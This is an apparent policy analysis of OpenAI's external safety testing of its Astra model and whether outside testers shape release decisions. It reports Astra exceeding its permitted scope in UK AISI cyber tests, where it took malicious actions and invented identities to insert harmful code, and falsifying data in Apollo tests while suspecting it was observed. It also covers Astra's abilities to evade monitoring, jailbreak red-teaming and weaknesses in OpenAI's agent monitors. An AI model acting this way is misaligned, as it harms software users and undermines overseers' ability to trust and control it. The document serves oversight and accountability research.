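Irregular also found a large increase in ability. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

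The definition of Critical depends on attacks against hardened systems. Irregular's results support the view that Astra was much more dangerous than Sol, but the staff tests come closer to meeting the definition. OpenAI's own experts probably did more than Irregular to determine the rating.

On 1 September OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. It did not credit an outside tester with the delay. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also links the work to the Hugging Face breach and the early signs that Astra might be Critical. Outside experts may still have helped spot those signs, depending on who made the August assessments.

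OpenAI also gave four unnamed private red-teaming organisations special access to Astra through a testing interface. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model capable enough to do the task, and none of the four organisations found one. OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations for them.

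Earlier outside testing may still have helped. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the company's confidence in Astra's resistance to jailbreaks partly to internal and external testing and repair. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds. In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also allowed fewer benign requests. OpenAI had improved training in areas where earlier models were weak, but it does not say that SecureBio's earlier result prompted this.

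Outside experts also influenced how OpenAI judged Astra's biological abilities. A two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders helped the company choose what to measure for the Critical level. A survey of 14 external experts then informed the thresholds for three new tests. In one test, a model predicts how mutations change a human protein's function. The threshold was 0.60, and Astra's best score was 0.40.

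Astra scored below the thresholds on all four biology tests OpenAI now uses for its Critical rating, so the company kept it at High. People who may never have used Astra helped set these new thresholds, which OpenAI calls preliminary and expects to change.

On 3 August, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation. In response, OpenAI planned clearer procedures for stopping such tests and reporting incidents.

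UK AISI later put Astra through simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly banned using it. In some of these runs, it invented identities to slip harmful code into open-source projects. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so UK AISI could not be sure it would behave this way in a real setting.

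Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In one of its simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's written reasoning included the suspicion that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about whether Astra was safe.

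OpenAI published these results, along with UK AISI's finding that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, and released the model anyway. The card's account of the testing names these organisations but not the Network. OpenAI acknowledged the monitoring problem but said it was confident in the release because its own evaluations showed that Astra stayed within safety restrictions more often than Sol. Apollo's doubts about low misbehaviour rates also apply to those evaluations.

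## What outsiders say about its influence on release decisions

Much of the published criticism of OpenAI's outside testing comes from people who have read the company's rules but never taken part in a release decision. These critics mostly doubt that the rules bind anyone. Assessors and former employees have seen more of the process, although their contracts limit what they can say. Disputes involving them are mostly about time and access.

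### Critics of the written rules

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the beta version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He welcomed the board's power to overrule Leadership because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive. But he asked how OpenAI would keep the board informed and how it would make directors feel able to use that power. He also wanted some outside members on the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

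Mowshowitz worried that nobody below Leadership could block a launch. He proposed that a potentially risky release should require approval from the Preparedness team, the SAG, Leadership and the board, and that any of the four could order an immediate halt in an emergency. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the failed launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise against going ahead but had no veto. Under his scheme, a tester with a serious finding would have to convince only one of the four bodies, whereas under OpenAI's rules the tester has to convince Leadership, or a board willing to overrule it.

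Mowshowitz thought the beta's promises on audits and red teaming were great in principle but "easy to ignore" if OpenAI didn't mean them. He added that no small team, however skilled, can find everything internet users will find after release, so OpenAI should set its thresholds low enough to allow for what testers miss.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a site that evaluates AI companies' safety work, reviewed version 2 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found it better structured than the beta but too vague to constrain the company. For models rated High, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and he pointed out that this wording would fit any level of danger. He also found it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to make a biological threat before it reaches High. If a red teamer shows that a model could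 help one unusually able beginner, OpenAI could decide that the model reaches High or that it doesn't.

The beta promised audits, and Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had "ignored that commitment". He called the conditional wording in version 2 "weaker but more honest". OpenAI's record since then is slightly better than this suggests, because outside reviewers examined its methods for gpt-oss later in 2025, though they reviewed only one study of one model.

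Stein-Perlman advised readers to assume that OpenAI will do "whatever leadership wants". He did not expect the SAG, the Safety and Security Committee or the board to object to a decision, or to succeed if they did. This is hard for outsiders to check because most of the SAG's deliberations stay private, so a group that always agrees with Leadership would look much the same as one that Leadership overrules. OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026 shows that its leaders sometimes choose caution, but it does not show that anyone could have forced them to delay.

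Another of his objections would apply even if OpenAI acted on every report. He argued that red teaming a model's behaviour cannot provide strong evidence that the model isn't scheming, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. Outside testers can therefore more easily give OpenAI a reason to stop a release than a reason to go ahead.

Journalists have asked who at OpenAI is left to receive a warning. The newsletter Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that most of the company's safety-focused leaders had left or moved to other work. It concluded that the formal governance structure had become more important but also "increasingly opaque". A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI had reassigned, was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real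 power.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the Preparedness team as the third safety group OpenAI has split up, after superalignment and AGI readiness. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Turnover on this scale could leave nobody at OpenAI who remembers why a tester's report mattered, but it doesn't show that OpenAI lost or ignored a particular finding.

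### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine AI companies. A panel of seven experts assigned the grades, using public documents and survey answers that the institute had gathered up to 3 June. OpenAI received a C+ for risk assessment, as did Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the institute ranked OpenAI first in that area, citing its broad range of evaluations and its varied work with external testers. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3.

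The C+ covers more than outside testing. Its six indicators include OpenAI's own dangerous-capability tests and its bug bounties, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to a model before release. For GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model under review, the institute listed work by Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and unnamed red teamers.

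A separate indicator is whether independent experts check the company's own safety evaluations. The institute found no such checks for GPT-5.5 or for any other company's flagship model. OpenAI thus does well at inviting outsiders to look for new problems but poorly at letting them verify its conclusions. The audits promised in the beta version of the Preparedness Framework would have provided that verification.

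The Future of Life Institute also argued that payments from developers limit testers' independence. OpenAI says its payments never depend on results. In the survey, it listed METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it, and listed the same three as having no material commercial dependence on it. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular were not on either list.

OpenAI said in its survey response that external testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after its own staff were already using the model widely. Meta, by contrast, reported that external tests of its model were complete before broad internal use. OpenAI's answer is fairly good evidence that outside findings came too late to affect the decision to deploy GPT-5.5 internally, though they could still have affected the public release.

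Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. The Hugging Face breach made the risks of internal deployment much more concrete. The panel had already recommended that OpenAI evaluate those risks before broad internal use.

It also recommended removing Leadership's ability to override the SAG. The SAG would then have a veto, and a tester's report that persuaded the group would carry more weight. But Leadership appoints the SAG's members, so the change might achieve little unless OpenAI also changed how it chooses them, perhaps by adding the outside members Mowshowitz wanted.

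The grades are limited evidence about release decisions. The institute could not verify what companies told it, and its evidence predates GPT-5.6, Astra and the embedded assessments. The indicators for outside testing measure whether companies arrange it and on what terms, so a company could score well on them and still release every model on schedule, whatever the testers found.

An Illinois law, SB 315, may eventually provide better evidence. By the institute's summary, large AI developers must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 to check whether they have met the law's requirements for their safety frameworks. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor might be able to find out whether a tester's warning reached the SAG. But version 2 leaves so much to OpenAI's judgment that the company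 could disregard the warning and still pass the audit.

### Time to test

Press reports have more directly accused OpenAI of rushing its testing. They described compressed testing for GPT-4o in 2024, and by 2025 they said OpenAI had cut testing time to days. OpenAI answered that automated evaluations had made testing faster.

That answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can run overnight, but less convincing for expert red teaming. A biologist still needs time to learn how a model behaves, follow up on a strange response and work out whether it would work in a laboratory. Automation could free some of that time by handling routine questions, but only if OpenAI doesn't use the time saved to launch earlier.

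The known periods of outside access vary a great deal. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o in phases over almost four months, so any shortage of time did not affect the whole campaign. It may still have affected testing of the final version, which matters most for judging the finished safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access for any external evaluator was between two and three weeks, so others may have had much less. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra.

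Apollo's case shows how a lack of time can weaken a finding. OpenAI published the results, but when an assessor has to warn that the test was short, the SAG has less to act on, whether the results are reassuring or alarming.

Stein-Perlman also thought that OpenAI had rushed its evaluations to avoid delaying the launch. He would rather OpenAI add a safety buffer than delay releases, since he considers delays undesirable and usually unnecessary. OpenAI would cautiously estimate how much more capability better testing might have revealed, then treat the model as that much more capable. This would protect against hurried testing in general, but it would do less for a tester who found something unexpected in the final days before a release.

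### METR's access in 2026

METR's recent work shows that OpenAI can give outsiders much deeper access when it chooses to. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought METR in to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the data proved too limited, so OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more of it and run further experiments.

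The short initial visit supports the complaint that OpenAI gives outsiders too little time, though the return visits show that OpenAI sometimes responds when they complain. METR published its report on 26 August, about a week before OpenAI released Astra. By then OpenAI had announced stricter security and plans to rewrite the framework. The breach and the findings of OpenAI's own inquiries could explain those changes without METR's published report.

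*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a second project that went further, with three weeks of testing between 21 July and 11 August. Rein and Kaufman, one from METR and the other from Redwood Research, had access to OpenAI's codebase, internal documents and monitor configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page internal report went to OpenAI researchers and security staff.

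Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that the pair found several new weaknesses in the monitoring, and that OpenAI has since said it patched all those affecting its production safeguards, a claim METR has not evaluated. This is evidence that outside testers can get problems fixed, but not strong evidence about launches, because the pair were testing how OpenAI watches AI agents inside the company, not whether a model was safe to release. The work ended three weeks before OpenAI announced Astra, so the SAG could have taken the report into account, but it is unclear whether it did.

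The Red Teaming Network's published terms have offered members nothing comparable. Members' NDAs also make it hard to describe publicly what OpenAI did with their findings.

### The dismissals and the embedded assessors

In October 2026, OpenAI's relationship with METR became part of a dispute over the firing of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details.

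OpenAI disputed the researchers' account and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details about what the three had done.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to the SAG, the Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said she had asked the IT department to remove her access to an executive's email.

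Without the details of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished legitimate cooperation or enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule. Neither account describes OpenAI rejecting a METR finding. But an outside assessor depends on employees to explain systems and point out omissions from the official briefing. If those employees fear for their jobs, the assessor may learn less, even with the same formal access. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with external safety organisations.

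In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) took the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and has worked inside an AI laboratory, so he knows the pressures on staff. But the facts of these three cases are disputed and don't support so strong a conclusion.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and in November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

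On 12 September, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved in advance.

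Von Arx said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. The monitoring project that summer supports her point, since Rein and Kaufman could question roughly a dozen technical staff. An assessor who has to notify OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee may never hear from one who wants to raise a concern quietly.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, now the company's frontier assurances lead, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

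Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, and he thought the company had chosen credible partners. But he wrote that it did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI had presented the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier promise, and Mowshowitz read this as an apparent retreat. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. Apollo's own account of the project could show how much the restrictions mattered in practice.
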